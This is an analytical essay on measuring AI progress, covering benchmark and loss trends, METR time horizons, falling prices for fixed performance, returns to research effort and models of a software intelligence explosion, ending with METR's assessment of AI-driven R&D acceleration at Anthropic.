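Y is research output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is their productivity. The exponent 0.2 is roughly the share of research organisations' income that goes to equipment and other capital rather than to staff. It was not fitted to the history of AI. If K doubles every two years, K^0.2 doubles every ten years, as do papers and patents.

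The benchmark index grew much faster than that. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI took up a growing share of the world's computers, which their estimate of K misses. Nvidia's revenue, for instance, rose from 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022.

Their index is an imperfect measure of capability, though. Most benchmarks have a maximum score, so the index can grow indefinitely only because researchers keep adding new ones. If the number of people inventing benchmarks grows exponentially, the index may well grow exponentially too, however the best systems' abilities change.

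### OpenAI's loss figures

Loss, or log-perplexity, has the advantage that developers can't improve it by training a model for a particular exam. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, published internal measurements of how well each of the company's models since GPT-3.5 predicts the company's own program code, which was not in the models' training data. Code is more predictable than prose, so the losses are much lower than those in the scaling studies of web text.

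GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then barely changed for nearly three years. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the values off OpenAI's chart, found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The loss began to fall with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's models are now below 0.8. Pachocki says the model that started solving open problems in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. At a loss of 0.91, a model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 40%, compared with 47% at 0.76.

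Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. Automated research played a smaller part, although AI systems helped design the latest models.

The flat stretch may partly be a measurement error. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to one with a larger vocabulary. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model with the new tokenizer would have a higher loss per token even if it understood the code equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart understates progress after GPT-4. Zvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Zvi doubts that this explains the shape. Microsoft has since measured its MAI-2 model on the same data with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6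 Sol. That result allows a comparison between the two companies' models but doesn't verify the older values.

Taken at face value, OpenAI's losses can't follow a single exponential decline. Such a curve falls fastest at the start, whatever level it approaches, but these losses fell fastest at the end.

The recent fall, taken alone, might still be exponential. Testing that would require the reducible loss (the loss minus its floor), but Pachocki says nobody knows the floor for this code. He expects models to reach 0.68 to 0.70, so the floor is presumably lower.

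| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, GPT-4 | Reducible loss, model at 0.76 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 29% |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 48% |

The same two measurements could mean that developers removed a sixth of the reducible loss or nearly half of it. Without knowing the floor, nobody can tell whether the percentage removed each year is constant. Pachocki adds that as models approach the floor, smaller reductions in loss should bring larger leaps in intelligence. If so, a slowing decline in loss wouldn't show that capability was growing more slowly.

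Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the loss hardly changed, but METR's time horizon rose about 100-fold, from 3.5 minutes to roughly six hours. Most of that gain must have come from later stages of training and from letting models reason before they answer, which doesn't lower the loss. A forecaster looking only at OpenAI's loss in late 2025 would have concluded that progress had stopped, even though time horizons suggested it was faster than ever.

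### Why early growth can't reveal a ceiling

Many critics of the time-horizon chart accept that growth has been exponential but deny that it will continue to be. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), compares the extrapolations to assuming that a baby who doubled its weight in four months will keep doubling it until college. He says that shortages of energy and chips could limit growth, and that the methods behind recent gains may work only where a program can check the result.

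In the simplest S-curve, a quantity x approaches a ceiling K, and its growth rate is

growth rate = g(1 − x/K)

While x is much smaller than K, the bracket is nearly 1 and x grows exponentially at rate g. Growth slows as x approaches K. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1% of its ceiling and at first doubles every four months.

| Share of the ceiling | Growth rate | Doubling time at that rate | Time since 1% |
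|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99g | 4.0 months | 0 |
| 10% | 0.90g | 4.4 months | 14 months |
| 25% | 0.75g | 5.3 months | 20 months |
| 50% | 0.50g | 8 months | 27 months |
| 75% | 0.25g | 16 months | 33 months |

When x is at 1% of the ceiling, its growth rate is 1% lower than a true exponential's, a difference far too small to detect in any data on AI. A little over two years later, the growth rate has halved, but x is still about half of what the exponential would predict. METR's time horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two, so a single measurement could easily fail to show the slowdown, although a series would show it.

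METR doesn't fit S-curves to its data because it sees no sign of slowing, and because with only the early part of a curve, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling, K. This is a sound reason not to estimate K, but it isn't evidence that K is far away.

The data do set a minimum for K if g is constant. Suppose measurements could show that growth has slowed by less than 20%. Then x is less than 20% of K, so the ceiling is more than five times the present value. For a present horizon of 12 hours, the ceiling would be more than 60 hours, and at recent rates the horizon would reach 60 hours in less than a year.

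But g may not be constant. If Epoch AI is right that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as their predecessors, they may be on a new S-curve, much as Kurzweil supposed for successive technologies. A rising g could completely hide an approaching ceiling. Growth will therefore almost certainly slow at some point, but the S-curve objection gives no reason to expect the slowdown in any particular year.

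### Tidy tasks and real work

A benchmark trend may also not hold for ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Nathan Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistically tidy. A program can score all of them, almost none penalize a single mistake, and none involve other people or AI agents. When METR rated its tasks for messiness in 2025, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half.

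Witkin also criticises the tasks and the human completion times. About a third of the task families he could check had solutions on the public web, where models might have learned them. The completion times come from roughly three people per task, many of whom METR found through its own staff. METR paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, though it also paid bonuses for speed.

These flaws affect the level of the horizons more than their growth. Slow contractors would have made every model look better by about the same factor. But leaked solutions could distort the growth as well as the level if newer models have seen more of them.

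METR concedes much of this. It says that its times describe a new hire or a freelancer, not an employee who already knows the project, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. It also expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude, but it found similar exponential trends, from different starting points, in the other fields it has examined. Marcus complains that 50% success is a low bar. METR answers that the horizon at 80% success is shorter but has grown at a similar rate. Measuring the horizon at 99% would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

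The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they had models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that AI was behind on such work in late 2026, but a single round of tests can't show how fast it is catching up.

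Companies' records of their own AI use provide a more direct check. From these, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure adjusted upward for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. Horizons estimated from capability scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR measures task length by timing people who are new to the task, which could explain a factor of up to 10. That would still leave a factor of 3 or 4 unexplained.

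If the gap stayed at 33x, performance on real work would follow the same exponential about five doublings later, or 20 months at four months per doubling. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

Whether growth on real work looks slow depends on the success rate required. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents' success rate rises from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's kind of curve through the two points for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It therefore doubles every five months, only somewhat slower than on METR's own tests. The 80% horizon on the same curves hardly grows, from about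 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. The 80% values are very rough because they extrapolate to tasks much shorter than those in the data, but they agree with Naam's. The agents seem to have become much more likely to finish long tasks but only slightly more reliable on short ones.

The success rates behind OpenAI's averages also vary widely by type of task. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models. The company cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. If they now delegate harder problems of the same length, the success rates understate how fast the agents have improved.

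## The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Buyers of AI see its progress partly as falling prices. A customer who needs a certain quality of work can switch to cheaper models that match it as they come out. The resulting fall in price may partly reflect more efficient software, but prices also depend on chips, competition and how much money investors are willing to lose.

### The price of a benchmark score

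In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI's Roodman and Bye (2026) measure the "price of thought", the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score. They find that it has fallen about 47% per quarter, or 13x a year, slightly faster than the tenfold yearly fall Altman claimed.

The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written with Luke Emberson, uses five benchmarks with results since 2023. Two test mathematics, one tests science, and two use chess and other game puzzles. For each score and date, the researchers looked for the cheapest model that could reach that score. They accounted for the number of tokens each model used as well as the price per token, so a model with cheap tokens and very long answers doesn't look cheaper than it is.

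The science test is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam at PhD level. In January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. The Portuguese news report *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, from Pplware, explains that Epoch AI counts random guessing as zero, so a score of 75% means 81.25% of the answers were correct. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question. The price fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, so this example is far from typical.

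Prices fell by 7x to 10x a year on the game puzzles and by 16x to 19x a year on mathematics. The price of a score fell fastest when a model had just reached it, by an average of 66% per quarter, or 75x a year. Two years later, it was falling by an average of 32% per quarter, or 4.7x a year. The slowdown was clear on three of the five benchmarks. One possible explanation, which Epoch AI didn't test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up.

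If price declines slow like this, the price of any one level of performance doesn't fall exponentially. The 13x figure is an average across levels of different ages, and it would drop if developers stopped reaching new levels.

The comparison with other technologies uses these rates:

| What became cheaper | Period | Fall in price per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | Since 2023 | 13x | 3.2 months |
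| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84x | 14 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51x | 20 months |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16x | 4.7 years |
| Electricity for US homes | 1892–1973 | 1.05x | 14 years |

Roodman and Bye say that AI's price has fallen six times faster than computing's, measured on a log scale (log 13 / log 1.51 ≈ 6.2). This means the price of AI halves about six times as often.

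The comparison is somewhat unfair because the series cover different periods. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the computing series stops in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973. More importantly, the AI series covers only three years, while the others cover decades, so their averages include slow stretches. The other series also track fairly uniform products, while the AI series combines very different services. And since AI runs on computers, part of the fall in its price comes from the continuing fall in the price of computing.

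### What other buyers pay

Epoch AI's rate applies to customers who always switch to the cheapest adequate model. Most don't, and the average price on offer has fallen much more slowly.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built price indices like those that statistical agencies use, covering January 2025 to July 2026. The simplest index, which follows each model's price after release, fell by only 7% a year because companies rarely change the price of a model already on sale. Zhu's main index estimates the price of a given capability across all the models on offer. It fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. A 40% fall means the price drops by a factor of 1.7 each year, far less than 13x.

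The two studies measure different things. Zhu's index includes old models that a careful buyer would avoid, and it gives prices per token. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above each of two levels of capability, which is closer to Epoch AI's method, and those prices fell by factors of only 1.6 and 2.3 a year. We can't tell from Zhu's data which rate is right for completed tasks, because the data include the token counts needed to calculate the cost of a task for only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs. For the tasks Zhu could price, the data don't establish that costs fell.

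Zhu's main index also fell in jumps. Half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall.

The rate also depends on the capability scale. Zhu found signs that six of the ten benchmarks anchoring the scale had leaked into training data. Leaving them out barely changed the models' ranking, but it slowed the fall in price to between 29% and 32% a year. A price index uses the distances between models, which, as with the ECI, are much harder to establish than their order.

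### How much of the fall is software?

Suppose the price of a benchmark score falls 13x in a year and chips provide 1.4x as much computation per dollar. Then

13 / 1.4 ≈ 9.3

and something other than hardware has to explain a factor of about 9. This is an upper bound on the contribution of software, not an estimate of it, because profit margins may have shrunk and developers may have trained their models for the tests. If a company charged three times its costs at the start of the year and only its costs at the end, software would account for at most 3.1x. (The bound fails if margins grew, since software would then have reduced costs by more than the price shows.)

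Nils Lehr, an economist commenting on Epoch AI's summary, asked how much of the fall in prices came from investors subsidising users. A subsidy that stays a constant share of costs wouldn't affect the rate of decline, because if a company always sells at half its costs, its prices fall as fast as its costs. Only a growing subsidy would make technical progress look faster than it was, and companies don't publish enough about their costs to show whether this has happened.

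Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove the effect of margins by looking at open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach, who also led the experiments with old and new Transformers, collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. The researchers then fitted

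log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · log(p/(1 − p)) + β₂ · t

where p is the benchmark score and t is time. β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3x (2.4x to 11.5x) | 4.6x (2.2x to 9.6x) | 3.2x (1.5x to 6.8x) |
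| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7x (5.3x to 25.9x) | 4.7x (1.9x to 11.3x) | 3.3x (1.4x to 7.9x) |

(All rates are per year, with 90% intervals in brackets.)

The last column is their estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3x a year, the figure Tadepalli gave the most weight. They divided by 1.43 to remove hardware gains, treating a 30% improvement as a 30% fall in cost. But the title of the source they cite describes a 30% rise in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead would make both estimates about 3.6x, a tiny difference compared with the intervals.

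The choice of models matters much more. With all open models included, the price of a given GPQA score fell by only 1.2x a year, which is less than the hardware gain alone, so the estimated software progress disappears. On mathematics it falls to 1.9x. Gundlach and colleagues defend the narrower sample by arguing that sensible buyers choose the best value, and that other models may have been built for speed or for different tasks. That is a good reason to use it for measuring what buyers can get. But at any given score, a later model stays in that sample only if it is cheaper, so even prices that varied at random would show some decline.

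Their "algorithmic" share is also broad, covering every technical change except hardware, including better training data and distillation. They compare it with an experimental study that found a 3.1x gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held fixed, but that is only about 1.8x a year.

Competition seems to have affected prices more on mathematics than on the science test. The price for all models fell 2.5 times as fast as the price for open models on mathematics, and 1.2 times as fast on the science test. Accounting for hardware reduces Epoch AI's 13x to 9.3x, and applying these factors would reduce it further, to between 3.7x and 8x. This is only an illustration, because the two studies cover different periods and tests.

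The rest of the fall in price comes from at least three kinds of software progress. Developers train models better, build smaller models that can do the same work, and write faster software for running them. Faster software can lower prices without changing the models or what they can do.

### Capability per parameter

Much of the fall in price comes from smaller models, which need less computation per token because they have fewer active parameters. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

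Xiao and colleagues describe this trend with their densing law. They define a model's capability density as the size of an equally capable reference model divided by the model's own size. In the first version of their paper, the highest density doubled every 3.3 months. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 open models instead of 29 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, or about 11x a year, for February 2023 to April 2025.

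To find the size of the equivalent reference model, Xiao and colleagues first trained small models to measure how loss on the benchmark answers falls as model size and training data increase. They then used larger models to fit an S-curve from loss to benchmark score. With these two relationships, they could work backwards from a new model's score to the loss the reference model would need, and then to the number of parameters. Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while some models from 2024 reached about 3.

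Xiao and colleagues attribute most of this growth to more and better training data. Llama 1 was trained on at most 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. This supports the view that data matters, but it also means part of the saving comes from spending more on training. The 11x figure therefore doesn't measure the efficiency of the whole process.

Compressing a larger model, by cutting out parts of it or by distillation, didn't reliably raise density. Of the compressed models that Xiao and colleagues examined, only one had a higher density than its original. They suspect that the others weren't trained for long enough.

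Prices fell even faster than density grew. The cheapest model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022 and 7.5 cents in August 2024. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the price halved every 2.6 months, or fell about 24x a year, while density grew 12x a year at the rate in the first version of their paper. They credit much of the twofold difference to better serving software, which, for example, uses a chip's memory more efficiently. Cheaper hardware and lower margins could also explain some of it.

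The main objection to the densing law is that it holds only for some abilities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which found almost no improvement in factual recall at a given model size, gives a reason from information theory. Experiments suggest that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Even if one can guess that a university was founded in the last 500 years, specifying the exact year takes another 9 bits (2⁹ = 512), which reasoning cannot supply. Storing the year therefore takes between two and five parameters. Better training can make a small model good at reasoning, but unless a model can look up obscure facts, it must be large to store many of them.

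Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that training on benchmark-like material inflates density, and that density ignores how long a model reasons before answering.

### Why the best model can become more expensive

Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. For a customer satisfied with Astra's work, the price had fallen by a factor of about 6.7. The comparison holds performance fixed, so it does not show how much better performance would cost.

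The two costs can move in opposite directions. Suppose the price of any fixed level falls by a factor g each year, while the best model improves so much that reaching its new level with last year's technology would have cost h times as much. The cost of using the best model then changes by

h / g

each year. If g is 13 and h is 100, old performance becomes 13 times cheaper while the best performance becomes 7.7 times more expensive. The price of a fixed level reveals only g.

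Gundlach and colleagues found that while the price of a fixed level of performance fell, the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose by 3x to 18x a year up to late 2025, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. Among the best-value models, about half of the improvement on GPQA over time disappeared once they accounted for higher spending per question. The share was much smaller for mathematics and software engineering.

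This also helps explain why AI doesn't feel cheaper to some customers. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, a Spanish news report, says that the credits in a monthly subscription seem to run out sooner with each new leading model. Subscribers who always move to the best model are paying for more capability instead of getting the same capability at a lower price.

However, higher spending may not explain most of the recent progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted an AI's success on a task only if it cost less than a set fraction of what a person would charge. Even under the strictest limit, time horizons doubled about every three months. The result might be too favourable, because among tasks of the same length, AI systems may succeed mostly on those that are cheapest for them. If the result holds, the best available AI has improved quickly even for buyers who spend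 no more than a fixed fraction of what a person would charge.

Cheaper models can also help developers advance the frontier. If running a model costs a seventh as much, a developer can afford about seven times as many attempts at reinforcement learning tasks. How much the next model improves depends on what it learns from those extra attempts, which price indexes don't measure.

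## Whether research effort can sustain the exponential

Trends in efficiency, scores and prices don't show how much research went into the gains. If developers sustained exponential improvement by hiring more researchers every year, progress will slow when hiring does, unless AI systems can do the extra research.

### What it took to keep Moore's law going

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the research effort behind improvements in computer chips in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the semiconductor industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have paid for. The density of components kept doubling on schedule, but by 2014 this took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

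The usual explanation is that people find the easiest ideas first. Tadepalli's two examples from AI are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. Both helped a lot, but they can only be discovered once.

### A trend in time or a trend in effort

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that records of this kind are hard to interpret. Suppose that efficiency S and cumulative research effort E both grow exponentially:

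S = e^(mt) and E = e^(gt)

The second equation gives t = ln E / g, and putting this into the first gives

S = E^(m/g)

Efficiency is then both exponential in time and a power law in effort. The two descriptions fit the past equally well, but if effort started to grow more slowly, efficiency would keep growing at the same rate under the first and more slowly under the second.

Engineers call the second relationship an experience curve, and usually measure effort by the number of units produced so far. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both kinds of curve on the costs of 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They fitted each curve to the data up to a past date and checked how well it predicted later costs. Experience curves predicted best, but time trends did almost as well because production had also grown exponentially.

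The same problem arises with AI. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4x a year since late 2022. A laboratory with 1,000 employees that grew at this rate for ten years would have more than 5 million.

Suppose instead that a laboratory's staff has grown at this rate and then stops growing. All its past research equals about 14 months of work by its present staff (1/0.86 years, where 0.86 is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor). Cumulative effort used to double every 10 months, but the next three doublings will take 14, 28 and 56 months. If software progress depends on cumulative effort, extending the old time trend will soon greatly overestimate progress.

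### The returns to research effort

The exponent m/g is the returns to research effort, r. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2 to the power r. As long as both grow exponentially, researchers can estimate it as

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

with both rates taken as logarithms. If efficiency improves 3x a year while research inputs double, r is log 3 / log 2, or 1.58, and each doubling of research triples efficiency. If inputs had to grow 4x a year to produce the same progress, r would be 0.79, and each doubling of research would improve efficiency only 1.7x.

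Chips had high returns by this measure. At a doubling every two years, the number of components per chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about 4 doublings. That puts r at about 5, so r can stay far above 1 even when ideas get much harder to find. Moore's law didn't accelerate, because chips couldn't do the industry's research and research effort grew only as fast as companies were willing to pay for it.

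### Why the threshold is one

That would change if AI systems took over AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Since efficiency is Eʳ,

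dE/dt = k · Eʳ

where k is a constant. Dividing both sides by E shows that cumulative research grows at the rate k · E^(r−1). If r is exactly 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the rate rises with every improvement, and if r is below 1, it falls. Each doubling of cumulative research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth |
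|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 23 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14 months | 16 months | 3.5 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.07 | 12 months | 11.4 months | 10.9 months | 7.8 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 16 days |

With r at 1.07, progress speeds up forever in theory, but the tenth doubling still takes almost eight months. For an explosion to last only a year or two, r must be well above 1 or the first doubling must be much shorter. Eth and Davidson expect a shorter first doubling. They argue that soon after full automation, a laboratory could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, so the pace would jump before the feedback loop had any effect.

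Eth and Davidson also discuss two obstacles. Researchers need chips for experiments, and training each new generation of models can take months. They think there are plausible ways around both, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need.

The evidence conflicts on whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back research. Tadepalli cites Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who estimated the elasticity of substitution between research staff and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, additional researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is near zero, they achieve almost nothing without more compute. Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted all research compute, but roughly zero when they counted the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the leading models.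 If the second estimate is right, a shortage of compute could stop an explosion even if r is high.

### Published estimates of r

Tadepalli compares his own estimate with those of Eth and Davidson, Erdil and colleagues (2024), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
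| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Several fields (Eth and Davidson) | Not given | 1 to 4 |
| Prices and training compute (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Four of the six ranges include values on both sides of 1, so they can't show whether progress would accelerate or fade.

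Both parts of the ratio are open to question. Tadepalli divides by the growth in staff at leading laboratories. He notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew only about 23% a year, and using that figure would raise his r from 1.07 to about 4.4. Counting the compute used for experiments as a research input would lower it to 0.8. Economists can defend any of these choices, since ideas come from the whole field and experiments are part of research.

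The growth in efficiency is just as uncertain. Tadepalli's 2.5x a year is an average of four rates, and each would give a different r on its own:

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Weight in the average | r if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Falling prices on the GPQA science test | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Pre-training compute for language models | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute for image recognition | 1/6 | 1.07 |
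| Language-model methods that help equally at every scale | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The periods don't match either. The last three rates cover roughly the decade from 2012, while the staff numbers start in late 2022. If laboratories were growing more slowly before then, dividing by the recent growth in staff makes r too low.

### How far scale dependence inflates r

The last row of the table is so low because it leaves out the Transformer and other scale-dependent innovations, whose benefit grows with training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why such methods inflate estimates of r. Suppose a method gives a 1.1x gain when researchers discover it and a 4x gain once training compute has grown 1,000-fold. Estimates based on past progress would include the whole 4x as a return to research. But during a software explosion,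 compute would hardly grow, so researchers would get only the 1.1x.

The size of the error depends on how much compute grows between the discovery and the measurement. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the methods behind their previous one, and he works through an example with invented numbers:

- In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵.
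- The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model. The apparent gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3x.
- To remove the effect of extra compute, the company tests the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ operations. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, so the gain is 2.5x.

Davidson concludes that the bias is probably small. On a log scale, the correction removes about a quarter of the growth in efficiency, and therefore a quarter of r. That would lower Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 1.4, still well above the threshold of 1. But if an estimate of 1.07 had the same bias, the corrected value would be about 0.8, and the prediction would change from acceleration to fading.

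But Davidson's numbers may exaggerate the bias. They imply that the gain rises by a third when compute triples, roughly in proportion to C^0.26. That is almost as steep as the C^0.33 that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, but most other improvements in their experiments hardly depended on scale.

The estimate of 0.10 overcorrects because it removes everything the Transformer contributed, including savings that were available when it was discovered and would have been available on fixed hardware. A fair correction would remove only the growth in those savings since then. Davidson calls on companies to publish this kind of comparison, which they could make by training a smaller model with their newest methods.

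### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli argues that a single r can't settle the question anyway. The standard model treats research as one quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. He points out that by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

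He models research as a collection of tasks that must all be done. AI can improve by doing more of the tasks, which he calls capability, or by producing more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, which he calls efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, a laboratory has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires the returns to both to be above 1.

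The 1.07 is his estimate for efficiency, and his estimate for capability is 3.45. To get the 3.45, he starts with METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. He also assumes that tasks can partly substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.61.

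The last two steps are weak. The 60% comes from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had included tasks longer than one hour, the returns would have fallen to about 1.4. METR also chose these tasks for a test, so their lengths may not resemble those of real research tasks. Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI research, and if tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all, the returns would again be about 1.4. Under both pessimistic assumptions, the returns would be about 0.5.

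Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of them and capability returns in 85%. Both were above 1 in 49%, which he counts as explosions. He warns that the 49% isn't a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. His more robust result is that efficiency returns were the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

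The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and including it could make an explosion less likely. On the other hand, AI never fully automates research in the model, and AI judgement that surpasses the best people's counts only as a gain in efficiency. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* depend heavily on that kind of judgement.

### METR's study of Anthropic

All these estimates use data from before AI did much of the research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports METR's 11-week study of a company where AI does much of the research. METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute records and internal staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

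Scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index's arbitrary scale doesn't affect this ratio, because rescaling the index would multiply both slopes by the same factor. METR's overall estimate of a doubling (range 1.3x to 3x) uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline.

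METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster and so can't explain the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If so, without AI's help the pace would have risen only to about 1.2 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.2 × 0.9).

The size of the speed-up depends partly on the baseline and on when the change is assumed to have begun. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look faster. Around the release of its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, Anthropic estimated that growth had risen 1.9-fold if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but 4.3-fold if it came with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single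 jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. That interpretation is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included.

METR adds that the index could overstate real progress, because its tasks have answers that are easy to check.

Staff give much higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure staff gave for an earlier model a few months before. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, since people gave them quickly in informal polls. Even if the answers are accurate, a company doesn't speed up 12-fold when its employees do, because they may spend the time saved on less valuable work or wait for experiments that take as long as before.

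METR's findings don't show that r is above 1 either. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep speeding up without growth in chips or staff, but Anthropic's chips and staff weren't fixed. METR also heard that AI mostly assisted researchers instead of working alone. If AI doubled every researcher's output and then stopped improving as a research assistant, progress would run at twice the old pace for a while, even with an r of 0.5, and then slow again as ideas got harder to find.

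METR had data that could help distinguish these cases, including Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency. It saw no sign of a serious shortage of algorithmic ideas, compute or data that would halt progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

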